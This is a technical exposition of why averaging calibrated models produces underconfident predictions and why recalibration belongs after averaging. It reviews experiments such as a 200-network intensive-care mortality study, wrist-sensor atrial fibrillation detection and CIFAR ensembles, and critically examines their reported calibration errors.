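### The deviation-from-calibration score

Rahaman and Thiery explain the loss of confidence with a measure they call the deviation from calibration:

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)].

The first term is the model's Brier score. The second is the Brier score the model would have if its predicted risks were the true risks. The difference is positive for an overconfident model, which does worse than its predictions imply, and negative for an underconfident one.

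Because Y is 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the expression expands to

DC(p) = E[Y − p − 2Yp + 2p²] = E[(Y − p)(1 − 2p)].

When analysts average several models, the terms Y, p and 2Yp simply take their mean values over the members. Only 2p² behaves differently. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, and the difference is the variance between the models. This gives the identity

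DC(p̄) = average of DC(p_m) − 2V,

where V is the variance between the models' predictions for a patient, averaged over patients. Rahaman and Thiery write the last term as a weighted sum of squared differences between pairs of models, which is the same quantity and also allows for unequal weights.

A calibrated model has a score of zero, because Y − p averages zero among patients with the same prediction. Rahaman and Thiery define a calibrated model more strictly, as one that gives every patient their true risk. Under that definition, all calibrated models would make the same predictions. But the factored form of the score shows that moderate calibration is enough, so the identity also applies to models like those in case B.

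If calibrated models disagree, their average has a score of −2V, which is below zero, so the average can't be calibrated. In case B, V is 0.0008, so the score is −0.0016. In case A, a single model has a score of 0.005, and averaging two models lowers it to 0.0025. As the number of models grows, 2V approaches 0.005 and the score approaches zero.

The score measures confidence relative to a risk of 50%, which can be misleading for rare events. A model that predicts 12% for patients with an event rate of 8% has a negative score, although its problem is simply that it overestimates risk. An average of calibrated models doesn't have this problem, because its mean prediction equals the overall event rate. In that situation,

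DC(p̄) = 2 × [variance of p̄ − covariance of p̄ and Y].

A negative score then means that the event rate rises faster than the predicted risk, so the predictions are too close to the average risk.

The identity also gives a minimum for the calibration error that averaging introduces. If the averaged predictions of calibrated models span a range R, such as 0.08 for predictions from 6% to 14%, their true calibration error is at least 2V/R. In case B this minimum is 0.0016/0.08 = 0.02, which equals the actual error. The minimum is only 0.0004 for calibrated models whose predictions have a standard deviation of one percentage point between models and whose averages run from 0 to 50%.

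### The linear-pool theorem

Statisticians knew this result before researchers applied it to neural networks. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is "necessarily uncalibrated and lacks sharpness". Sharpness is how far the forecasts spread from the average risk. They conclude that a weighted average, or linear pool, needs recalibration even if every forecast in it is calibrated.

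Their solution is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters let the transformation spread the predictions out. A follow-up, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), extends the approach to forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as case B but larger differences. Two calibrated models each predict 25% or 75%. The event never happens when both predict 25%, always happens when both predict 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. The average of their predictions has a true calibration error of 0.125. The paper also simulates two logistic regressions that each use one of two predictors, and finds that the average is clearly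 less well calibrated than either model.

### Confidence and accuracy in an ensemble

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing a model's accuracy with its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted class. Each member gives its own predicted class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's predicted class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed its members' average confidence.

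Suppose the members of an ensemble are correct for 80% of patients and have an average confidence of 80%. If the ensemble is correct for 84%, it must be underconfident by at least four points, because its average confidence is at most 80%. Wu and Gales prove more generally that if the average confidence of every member and of the ensemble matches its accuracy, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. Ensembles are usually built to improve accuracy, and when the members are calibrated in this sense, an ensemble that achieves this must be underconfident.

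*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast El Niño, gives the same explanation. Averaging makes the predictions more accurate but prevents the probabilities from rising to match the accuracy. The paper notes that this mismatch can affect variational and other Bayesian methods as well as ensembles of separately trained networks.

This argument often does not work for rare events. If all the models give every patient a risk below 50%, they all predict "no event" for everyone, so the ensemble has the same accuracy as each member, and its confidence is exactly the average of theirs. In Case B, for example, the ensemble is underconfident across the range of risks, but we can't detect this by comparing its overall accuracy with its overall confidence, because both are 90%.

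Averaging models preserves mean calibration. Wu and Gales prove that if each member's average prediction for every class matches how often that class occurs, the ensemble's does too. For clinical risk models, this means that if every member has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1, so does their average.

Wu and Gales also identify a case where averaging preserves full calibration. Every member must be calibrated and must assign each predicted risk to the same patients as the other members do. The members then make identical predictions, so averaging does not change the predicted risks.

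### The Bayesian argument for marginalising

In Bayesian theory, the marginalised prediction should be calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over all future events and updates it by the rules of probability after each outcome. Dawid proves that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run on any set of forecasts chosen without knowledge of their outcomes, such as all forecasts near 30%.

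The theorem describes what the forecaster believes, which can be wrong. Dawid shows that, under weak conditions, the forecasts will in fact be calibrated in the long run if the model includes the process that generates the data and the prior doesn't rule out any of the model's parameter values.

A related result comes from averaging over possible values of the true parameters, and it doesn't need a long run. If the true parameters are drawn from the prior and outcomes follow the model's likelihood, the marginalised prediction is the probability of the event given the development data and the patient's predictors. Averaged over all the situations the prior describes, patients with a marginalised prediction of 10% therefore have an event rate of 10%.

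In one of Dawid's examples, all event rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand. If r of the first n patients have the event, the predicted risk for the next patient is (r + 1)/(n + 2). A hospital with two events among ten patients therefore gets a prediction of 3/12, or 25%. If hospitals' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those with two events among ten patients have an average true rate of 25%, so the prediction is calibrated across hospitals.

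This is consistent with the linear-pool theorem, because a single posterior sample isn't calibrated. Its prediction differs from the marginalised prediction by chance, as in case A. The deviation-from-calibration score of one exact posterior sample is 2V, where V is the variance across the posterior. Averaging many samples reduces this score to zero.

A model can be calibrated across many hospitals and still have a large calibration error in individual ones. Among hospitals with two events in ten patients, the true rate differs from 25% by about ten percentage points on average. If the prediction stays fixed at 25%, validating it on thousands of patients from one hospital will reveal that hospital's error but won't reduce it. Dawid's forecaster avoids this by learning from every outcome, but a clinical model with fixed parameters receives no such feedback. Without feedback, a Bayesian expects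 to be calibrated only under a further condition, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*.

### When the prior, the likelihood or the posterior is wrong

If hospitals' true event rates were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, those with two events in ten patients would have an average true rate of about 13%. The prediction of 25% would be almost twice that. More data from the hospital would gradually correct this error, because the observed events would outweigh the prior.

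More data won't correct a wrong likelihood. If a model leaves out an important interaction between two predictors, the posterior concentrates on the best parameters available without that interaction. The posterior samples then give very similar predictions that share an error, so averaging them hardly changes the predictions.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no prior guarantees calibration for every process that could generate the data. For any forecaster, it constructs a process that makes the forecasts wrong, such as one where the event has a probability of 60% whenever the forecaster gives a risk of 10%. Patients don't behave like this, but the proof shows that Bayesian updating can't guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data.

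Even with the right prior and likelihood, the posterior for a neural network can only be approximated. Rahaman and Thiery note that it has many separate peaks, and that methods which start from one solution explore only a tiny part of it. Variational inference with an independent normal distribution for each parameter ignores correlations between parameters and tends to produce an approximation that is too narrow.

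Averaging over an exact posterior gives calibrated predictions because the disagreement between samples cancels their individual overconfidence. An approximate posterior does not guarantee this balance. The average remains overconfident if the samples disagree too little to offset their overconfidence, and becomes underconfident if they disagree too much. The same applies to networks trained with different seeds, and training methods that make each network less confident can make the average underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery observed this on image data, including with dropout.

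### Why recalibration belongs after averaging

In case B, recalibrating each model before averaging would change nothing, because both are already calibrated. The average would still have an error of 0.02. Recalibrating the average instead would change 6% to 2% and 14% to 18%, giving every patient their true risk.

The order of recalibration and averaging matters because of the deviation-from-calibration identity. The average has a score of zero when the members' mean score is 2V, so the members should be somewhat overconfident. Recalibrating them before averaging removes the overconfidence that averaging would have offset.

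Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend pool-then-calibrate, in which the analyst averages the members' probabilities and then fits a single temperature to the average, using held-out data. They also tested applying one shared temperature to all the members, chosen so that the average fits best. This worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate, and it left the individual networks slightly overconfident and the average nearly calibrated.

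Wu and Gales also conclude that analysts should calibrate the ensemble's predictions rather than those of its members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt, too, prefer a shared temperature to separate ones, although it could worsen the ECE in one of their four tasks. They chose the temperature by log-likelihood, which doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

For a rare event, temperature scaling is a poor choice because it moves all risks below 50% in the same direction. In case B, the low predictions should be lower and the high ones higher. The temperature with the best log-likelihood would lower all of them slightly and increase the calibration error from 0.020 to about 0.023. Logistic recalibration, which fits an intercept as well as a slope, would reduce the error to about 0.009. With enough patients, a flexible curve could remove it completely.

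Recalibration can't restore information that averaging has discarded. Suppose two models give one group of patients risks of 5% and 15%, and another group 15% and 5%. The average is 10% for both groups. If the first model is more reliable, the second group has the higher event rate, but no adjustment of the average can separate the two groups. In this situation, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest stacking, which means fitting a new model that takes all the models' predictions as inputs.

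Recalibration also adds noise when it is fitted on few patients. In a test on credit data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that flexible recalibration of an average of two models raised its log-likelihood penalty from 0.52 to 0.75. With a small data set, it is safer to estimate only an intercept and a slope. After recalibrating, analysts need separate patients to measure the final model's calibration error.

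## The intensive-care mortality experiment with 200 networks

Averaging can improve or worsen calibration, so researchers have to measure its effect on real patient data. In an early experiment with health records, Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 neural networks to predict death in hospital among intensive-care patients. They computed the ECE and ACE of each network and of the average of all 200 predictions. Averaging lowered both errors by about a tenth on the validation set. The published figures don't show whether a gain that small is more than chance.

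### Patients and models

The main data set, MIMIC-III, has the records of 46,520 patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital. Dusenberry and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The validation set had 5,637 admissions, 4,864 of adults and 773 of newborns. The researchers also predicted deaths in eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions from across the United States, which they split in the same proportions.

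Each network converts every item in a patient's record, such as a drug, a laboratory result or a word in a clinical note, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It combines the embeddings for each day, processes the days in order, and adds fixed characteristics such as age and sex. It then outputs a probability of death. The 200 networks differed only in their random seeds.

The researchers also trained five Bayesian versions, each with learned distributions for different parameters:

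- the embeddings
- the output layer
- the hidden and output layers
- the recurrent, hidden and output layers
- all parameters (the "fully Bayesian" model)

Each version's prediction is the average over 200 posterior samples. This requires far fewer parameters than an ensemble. The version with Bayesian embeddings has 7.22 million parameters, while an ensemble of 200 ordinary networks with 6.16 million each has 1.2 billion.

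### What averaging changed

The table compares the 200 single networks with their average on MIMIC-III. Standard deviations between networks are in brackets.

| Measure | Single networks, validation | Average of 200, validation | Single networks, test | Average of 200, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR | 0.4496 (0.0025) | 0.4564 | 0.3886 (0.0059) | 0.3921 |
| AUROC | 0.8753 (0.0019) | 0.8774 | 0.8623 (0.0031) | 0.8643 |
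| Log-likelihood penalty | 0.2037 (0.0030) | 0.1999 | 0.2088 (0.0038) | 0.2051 |
| ECE | 0.0176 (0.0040) | 0.0157 | 0.0162 (0.0043) | 0.0157 |
| ACE | 0.0210 (0.0042) | 0.0191 | 0.0233 (0.0057) | 0.0191 |

AUC-PR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of deaths that a model flags at a given threshold, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of all patients who die.

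Every measure improved. This was certain in advance for the log-likelihood penalty, but not for ECE or ACE. On the validation set, the AUC-PR rose by 2.7 standard deviations across the networks, the AUROC rose by 1.1, and the log-likelihood penalty fell by 1.3. ECE and ACE improved less, each falling by about half a standard deviation.

The test results for calibration need caution because the table probably repeats one set of results by mistake. It gives the averaged prediction an ECE of 0.0157 and an ACE of 0.0191 on both sets of patients, and two matches to four decimal places would be a remarkable coincidence. All five Bayesian models have different errors on the two sets, and the single networks' average ACE is 0.0023 higher on the test set. Dusenberry and colleagues printed the same values for the averaged prediction in a 2019 version of the paper.

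If the repeated values come from the validation set, averaging reduced both the ECE and the ACE by 0.0019. If they come from the test set, it reduced the ECE by only 0.0005 and the ACE by 0.0042. In either case, the effect on the other set is unknown. The test set would give the fairer comparison, because developers usually choose a network's settings by its results on the validation set.

### Comparing the gain with chance

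If the reductions of 0.0019 are correct and the single networks' errors are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the networks had a lower ECE than the ensemble of all 200, and about a third had a lower ACE. A developer who trained one network would therefore have had a fair chance of doing better than the ensemble on these patients.

The standard deviation between networks measures how much the error changes when researchers retrain the network and test it on the same patients. This variation gives the mean ECE of 200 networks a standard error of only 0.0003, so chance differences between random seeds can't explain a difference of 0.0019. Chance in which patients were included still might, because all the comparisons on the validation set use the same 5,637 admissions. The standard deviation between networks therefore doesn't show whether the gain is real.

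The noise floor indicates roughly how much of each error comes from the choice of patients. If every patient had a 10% risk of death, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ACE of about 0.010 with ten bins. The floor is lower when risks vary, and is between 0.007 and 0.008 for both ACE and ECE when they vary enough to give an AUROC of 0.875. The errors measured with ten bins are two to three times as large, so both the single networks and their average were probably somewhat miscalibrated.

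This estimate depends on the event rate, which is unclear. Dusenberry and colleagues write that 9,974 of the 46,520 patients died, or 21%, and give the ratio of deaths to survivors as one to four. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 5,748 deaths in hospital among 49,785 adult admissions, or 11.5%. Adding the 7,870 newborns, without counting any deaths among them, lowers the rate to about 10%. The 21% figure may include deaths after the hospital stay.

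The networks' results also suggest an event rate of about 10%. The single networks had an average log-likelihood penalty of 0.204. A calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.875 would have a penalty of about 0.22 at an event rate of 10%, and about 0.34 at 21%. These estimates assume that the logits of the predicted risks are normally distributed among patients who die and among patients who survive, with the same spread in both groups.

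The number of bins is a bigger problem, because the paper doesn't give it. Nixon and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with this one, tested between 10 and 50 bins. With the same spread of risks, the ACE floor would be about 0.007 with 10 bins, 0.010 with 20 and 0.016 with 50. An ACE of 0.0191 is clear evidence of miscalibration if the paper used 10 bins, but with 50 it is close to that of a perfectly calibrated model.

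### A paired bootstrap for the difference

Anyone with the individual predictions and outcomes could test the gain with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of patients.
2. Compute the ECE of each of the 200 networks on this sample, and take the mean.
3. Compute the ECE of the averaged prediction on the same sample, and subtract it from that mean.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take a 95% confidence interval for the gain from the percentiles of the differences.

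The same steps work for ACE. Drawing patients instead of admissions is important because some patients appear more than once, and treating their repeated admissions as independent could make the interval too narrow. *Finding the best trade-off between performance and interpretability*, a study of length of stay, reports 58,976 admissions for the 46,520 patients in MIMIC-III.

Computing both errors on the same sample removes much of the noise from their difference. If a sample happens to include unusually many deaths among patients with predicted risks near 20%, the event rate in that range rises for all the networks and for their average. This changes all the errors in a similar way, so most of the change cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

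The gain would have to be very consistent across samples to be convincing. On 5,637 admissions, the sampling error of a single ACE with ten bins is roughly 0.003. If the two ACEs varied independently, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.004, more than twice the gain of 0.0019. For the 95% interval to exclude zero, the ACEs would need a correlation of about 0.95 across samples. The networks are similar enough for this to be possible, but the published means and standard deviations aren't enough to confirm it.

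The upward bias tends to hide part of any true improvement, so an interval that includes zero wouldn't show that averaging has no effect. An analyst could reduce this problem by applying one of the noise corrections to both errors in every bootstrap sample.

Dusenberry and colleagues bootstrapped the AUC-PR, AUROC and log-likelihood, but not the calibration error. Their intervals look far too narrow. They report the ensemble's validation AUROC as 0.8774 ± 0.0005, but with about 560 deaths the 95% interval should extend nearly 0.02 in each direction. Dividing that margin by the square root of 1,000, the number of bootstrap samples, gives about 0.0006. The reported intervals may therefore describe the precision of the bootstrap average rather than how much the result would vary with other patients.

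### The Bayesian networks

The table shows the errors of the averaged predictions for the ensemble and the five Bayesian models, in order of validation ECE.

| Model | Validation ECE | Validation ACE | Test ECE | Test ACE | Validation log-likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 200 networks | 0.0157 | 0.0191 | 0.0157 | 0.0191 | 0.1999 |
| Bayesian embeddings | 0.0167 | 0.0194 | 0.0163 | 0.0221 | 0.2002 |
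| Bayesian hidden and output layers | 0.0194 | 0.0212 | 0.0173 | 0.0240 | 0.2045 |
| Fully Bayesian | 0.0226 | 0.0192 | 0.0178 | 0.0197 | 0.2068 |
| Bayesian recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.0240 | 0.0228 | 0.0182 | 0.0247 | 0.2109 |
| Bayesian output layer | 0.0263 | 0.0217 | 0.0241 | 0.0279 | 0.2189 |

The fully Bayesian model ranks fourth of six on validation ECE but second on validation ACE. Its ECE is 0.0059 higher than the ECE of the model with Bayesian embeddings, but its ACE is 0.0002 lower. The rankings may differ because overestimates and underestimates cancelled in the highest equal-count bin, as in the earlier example of hospital B. Dusenberry and colleagues also don't state whether their ECE uses the probability of death or the probability of the predicted class.

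The calibration errors alone aren't enough to determine which Bayesian model is best. The log-likelihood penalty ranks the models in the same order as ECE on the validation set, but it also reflects how well they separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

The table can't show whether marginalising over posterior samples improved calibration, because Dusenberry and colleagues report the Bayesian models' errors only after averaging. For the ensemble, readers can compare the average with a typical member. A Bayesian model's ECE of 0.0226 could be an improvement on single samples with 0.030, or a deterioration from single samples with 0.015.

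A single ordinary network cannot replace the missing baseline. Four of the five Bayesian models had a higher validation ECE than the ordinary networks' mean of 0.0176, but they were also trained differently and sometimes differed in size. The fully Bayesian model and the one with Bayesian recurrent, hidden and output layers had only 16 recurrent units and no hidden layer, while all the others had 1,024 recurrent units and a hidden layer of 512. Differences in calibration between the Bayesian models may therefore come from their size as much as from which parameters were treated as uncertain.

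The right baseline for the averaged prediction's calibration error is the mean error of the individual models. To compute it, an analyst would use one posterior sample to predict every patient's risk, calculate the ECE and ACE, repeat this for 200 samples, and average the results. Dusenberry and colleagues instead drew 200 new samples for each patient. Taking one of these draws per patient would mix predictions from thousands of slightly different models, whose errors could partly cancel within a bin.

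Dusenberry and colleagues write that all the Bayesian models were comparable to the ensemble or better on log-likelihood, but their MIMIC-III results don't support this. The ensemble has the lowest log-likelihood penalty on both the validation and test sets, and the model with a Bayesian output layer is clearly worse. The claim seems to date from the paper's first version, of June 2019, where the penalties were about 0.71 for every model and the ensemble was among the worst. Those figures can't have been right for models this accurate, since predicting 50% for every patient gives a lower penalty, 0.693.

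On eICU, the fully Bayesian model had the lowest validation penalty, 0.1377, compared with 0.1435 for the ensemble. The ensemble had the highest test AUROC, but its test penalty was 0.2435, far above the Bayesian models' 0.154 to 0.181. A misprint in the first decimal digit could explain this. The paper reports no calibration errors for eICU, so its evidence on averaging and calibration comes from a single hospital.

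### An adaptive error that hardly changes

Dusenberry and colleagues also trained 200 networks to predict which of 285 categories a patient's diagnosis at discharge would fall into. Each admission seems to have had exactly one correct category, because the recall for a network's five most probable diagnoses is five times the precision (0.7126 and 0.1425 on the validation set).

| Measure | Validation mean | Validation SD | Test mean | Test SD |
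|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0446 | 0.0072 | 0.0499 | 0.0082 |
| ACE | 0.004219 | 0.00000007 | 0.004219 | 0.00000008 |

The standard deviation of the ECE across the networks was 16% of its mean, while the ACE was the same for almost every network. The ACE was also less than a tenth of the ECE, but this doesn't show that the networks were well calibrated, because an error averaged over 285 diagnoses can't exceed 2/285, or 0.0070.

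The many near-zero probabilities dominate an average over diagnoses and may be part of the explanation, but they don't easily explain why the validation and test values agree to four significant figures. The two sets contain different patients, so the number with each diagnosis, and therefore the ACE, should differ by chance. A calculation error is a plausible alternative explanation.

In either case, this ACE is useless for comparing the networks, and an average of their predictions might well have had the same ACE. The paper doesn't report the calibration of the averaged prediction for diagnoses.

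### How much the networks disagree about one patient

The 200 mortality networks had almost the same AUROC, but for some patients their highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. A developer could present any of these networks as a well-performing model, so a patient's predicted risk can depend heavily on which random seed the developer used.

The gain in log-likelihood gives a rough idea of the disagreement about more typical patients. If the averaged predictions are nearly calibrated, averaging lowers the penalty for patients with a predicted risk of p by about

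V / (2p(1 − p)),

where V is the variance between the networks' predictions. At a risk of 10%, the overall gain of 0.0038 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 200 normally distributed predictions would then typically be about 14 points apart. This is only an approximation, because the amount of disagreement varied from patient to patient, even among those with the same average risk.

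Dusenberry and colleagues then examined whether the disagreement would change decisions. For each network, they chose the threshold that gave the highest precision while flagging 70% of the patients who died. At this AUROC and an event rate of 10%, a network would have to flag roughly one patient in five. They counted how many of the 200 networks flagged each patient.

The paper gives two patients from the validation set as examples. The networks' decisions were largely the same for one patient and deeply divided for the other. Two examples don't show how common such division is. The thresholds also differed between networks, so their decisions for a patient could differ because of the predicted risk, the threshold, or both.

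An averaged prediction hides this disagreement. An average risk of 15% could come from 200 networks that all predict between 14% and 16%, or from networks whose predictions range from 3% to 40%. Dusenberry and colleagues argue that doctors should see the difference, because a wide range suggests the model needs more training data from similar patients.

If a doctor has to choose now between treating and not treating, and the harms and benefits are fixed, the best choice depends only on the probability of the event, not on the range of the networks' predictions. When the ensemble approximates the posterior well, the average prediction is the best available estimate of that probability. The range is useful when the doctor can wait, order another test or rely more on clinical judgement. But a narrow range doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate, because the networks may share an error.

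Disagreement also increased with age, from newborns to the oldest quarter of adults, and was slightly higher for women than for men. Mortality followed the same pattern. Part of the increase is therefore expected, because a given difference in logits changes a predicted risk of 20% much more than one of 1%.

Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 between the two groups' AUC-PR across the 200 networks. The correlations between the oldest quarter of adults and other age groups were weaker, ranging from −0.18 to −0.37. Dusenberry and colleagues warn that an unlucky random seed could therefore harm some groups without affecting overall performance. They didn't compute ECE or ACE for each group, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging makes calibration more equal across groups.

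The model with Bayesian embeddings can also help locate the source of the uncertainty. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "no", had narrow distributions, while rare ones such as "labwork" had wide ones. Frequency was not the only factor, since "tracing" had the fifth narrowest distribution despite appearing about a quarter less often than the other nine words with the narrowest distributions.

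## Other experiments on averaging and calibration

Averaging makes predictions less confident, so it should reduce calibration error when the single models are overconfident and increase it when they are calibrated or underconfident. Several experiments measured calibration before and after averaging, and where the results are clear, they fit this prediction. The two clinical experiments also gave results in the expected directions, but neither is strong evidence.

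All of these experiments compute the ECE from the probability of the predicted class. None involves a rare event, for which this version of the ECE is least informative about averaging.

### Atrial fibrillation from a wrist sensor

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 25-second optical pulse recordings (photoplethysmography) taken at the wrist. The table compares a single network with an average over dropout runs and with an ensemble of separately trained networks, for each of two network designs.

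| Design | Prediction | ECE | ACE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Single network | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet | Dropout average | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.82 |
| AlexNet | Ensemble | 0.076 | 0.077 | 0.83 |
| ResNet | Single network | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | Dropout average | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.85 |
| ResNet | Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.86 |

The single networks were overconfident, and averaging lowered both ECE and ACE in every comparison. The averages were still overconfident, so the models' predictions differed too little for averaging to remove the overconfidence completely. ECE and ACE are almost identical here, unlike in the earlier rare-event examples.

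The 15,377 test recordings come from only 24 people, and all 9,580 recordings without atrial fibrillation come from five of them. Each of those five supplies about an eighth of the test set on average, so a network that is confidently wrong about one person could have an ECE 0.1 higher for that reason alone. That is larger than any of the reductions in the table, which are between 0.011 and 0.051. The two designs agree, but this is weak confirmation because both were tested on the same 24 people.

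The baseline is also the error of a single network rather than the mean error of many. In the MIMIC-III experiment, the standard deviation of the ECE across random seeds was almost a quarter of its mean, so the choice of seed could explain part of the difference.

Bench and colleagues also computed the errors separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation, and concluded that all the methods were less reliable within each group than overall. But a perfectly calibrated model would show the same pattern. Suppose it gives 100 recordings a 70% risk of atrial fibrillation, and 70 of them show it. The predicted class is right for those 70 and wrong for the other 30, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, although it is zero for all 100 recordings together.

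### Retinal images and mixup training

Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite effect on images from screening for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Their single networks had a mean ECE of 0.030. Averaging 30 networks gave a higher ECE of 0.049, but improved accuracy from 61% to 64%.

These networks were trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Training on an image labelled "60% diseased, 40% healthy" discourages extreme probabilities. Mixup often makes networks underconfident, and averaging then increases the underconfidence.

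The increase in ECE is three times the standard deviation between networks. But that standard deviation doesn't include random variation in the choice of patients, and the published results don't include the size of the test set. The networks were also poor classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a model that doctors would use.

The evidence from ordinary pictures is stronger because the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets have 10,000 images each. Rahaman and Thiery used mixup with dropout and with SWAG, two methods that draw many versions of one network. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the parameter values that the network passes through late in training and draws samples from it. The table compares the mean ECE of 20 single models with the ECE of their average.

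| Data | Method | Single models | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.049 | 0.091 |

Most of the increase in ECE comes from averaging the first few models. For networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 0.073 for a single network, 0.124 for an average of four and 0.139 for an average of 30. Averaging four networks thus produced 77% of the increase from averaging 30. This is about the share we would expect from the deviation-from-calibration identity, because the expected variance among M models is proportional to 1 − 1/M.

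### The same networks, overconfident and then calibrated

In the clearest test, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup, which left the networks overconfident, and averaged their predictions. They then calibrated each of the same networks with its own temperature and averaged the predictions again.

| Networks | Mean ECE of single networks | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|
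| As trained | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Each with its own temperature | 0.021 | 0.132 |

Averaging reduced the calibration error of the overconfident networks but increased that of the calibrated ones sixfold. The data, the networks and the accuracy (71% for single networks and 78% for the average) were the same in both cases, so the networks' confidence before averaging must explain the difference.

In the first row, averaging replaced the single networks' large overconfidence with a smaller underconfidence, which the ECEs alone don't show. The single networks' mean confidence was at most 0.806, which is 0.098 above their accuracy of 0.708, and the average can't be more confident than that. The average's accuracy was 0.784, so it could be overconfident by at most 0.022 overall. Its ECE of 0.059 therefore means that it was mostly underconfident.

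If the errors are mostly in one direction, averaging moved these networks from overconfident by 0.098 to underconfident by 0.059, a shift of 0.157, partly because accuracy rose and partly because confidence fell. As a rough rule, averaging lowers the calibration error only if this shift is less than twice the single models' overconfidence, or 0.196 here. If the networks had been overconfident by 0.05 and the shift had been the same, the average would have been underconfident by about 0.107, and calibration would have become worse.

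Wu and Gales also calibrated networks on CIFAR-100 before averaging them. They used ten networks of each design and plotted the results for LeNet (a small, older network), a DenseNet and a ResNet. The average was underconfident for all three designs.

They then combined four already recalibrated ensembles, with ECEs of 0.016 to 0.022, using weights chosen by likelihood. The combination had an ECE of 0.022, higher than the four ensembles' weighted mean of 0.018. The increase is in the expected direction but too small to be convincing. With 15 bins and 10,000 images, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy an ECE of up to about 0.011.

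### Four more tasks, with separate and shared temperatures

Fredsgaard and Schmidt repeated the comparison in November 2025 on a wider range of data. Besides CIFAR-10 images, they classified news articles by topic (AG News), land by forest type (Covertype) and chemical compounds into two classes (NCI1). They held out 5% of the training data to fit either a separate temperature for each model or one shared temperature that gave the average the best log-likelihood. Each cell of the table gives the mean ECE of the single models, followed by the ECE of their average.

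| Task | Test cases | Models | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.012 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.013 | 0.017 → 0.005 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 8 | 0.038 → 0.021 | 0.016 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.021 |
| Covertype | 116,203 | 8 | 0.001 → 0.003 | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.004 → 0.002 |
| NCI1 | 822 | 4 | 0.039 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.046 → 0.039 |

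The effects are largest on AG News. Scaling each model with its own temperature more than halved the single models' calibration error, but averaging the scaled models gave twice the calibration error of averaging the unscaled ones. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, with much smaller differences.

The other two tasks are uninformative. With 822 compounds and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy could have an average ECE of up to about 0.04, which is as large as most of the values in that row. On Covertype, all the errors are close to zero. Averaging raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.003 in this experiment but lowered it from 0.003 to 0.001 in another in the same paper.

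Fredsgaard and Schmidt also trained models without weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that helps to prevent overfitting. Averaging then lowered the ECE from 0.103 to 0.029 on AG News, from 0.143 to 0.105 on NCI1 and from 0.058 to 0.018 on CIFAR-10. The AG News models were certainly overconfident. They were right 88% of the time. If they had always given their chosen topic a probability of 88% and divided the rest equally among the other topics, their mean log-likelihood penalty would have been about 0.50. It was 1.085, which requires many confident mistakes. The same reasoning applies to the NCI1 models.

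These results suggest tuning the ensemble as a whole, even if its members become less well calibrated. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training at the best point for the average, the models trained for longer than when each stopped at its own best point. The single models generally became less well calibrated, but the average had a lower ECE on three of the four tasks and about the same on NCI1. Fitting a temperature afterwards brought no consistent improvement.

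Choosing the weight decay in this way lowered the ECE of the average from 0.009 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10, raised it from 0.001 to 0.004 on Covertype and didn't change it in the other two tasks. The criterion was again the log-likelihood, not the ECE.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a table of cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combined six such models on 153 classification tasks and measured the ECE with 15 bins on TabArena, a subset of these tasks.

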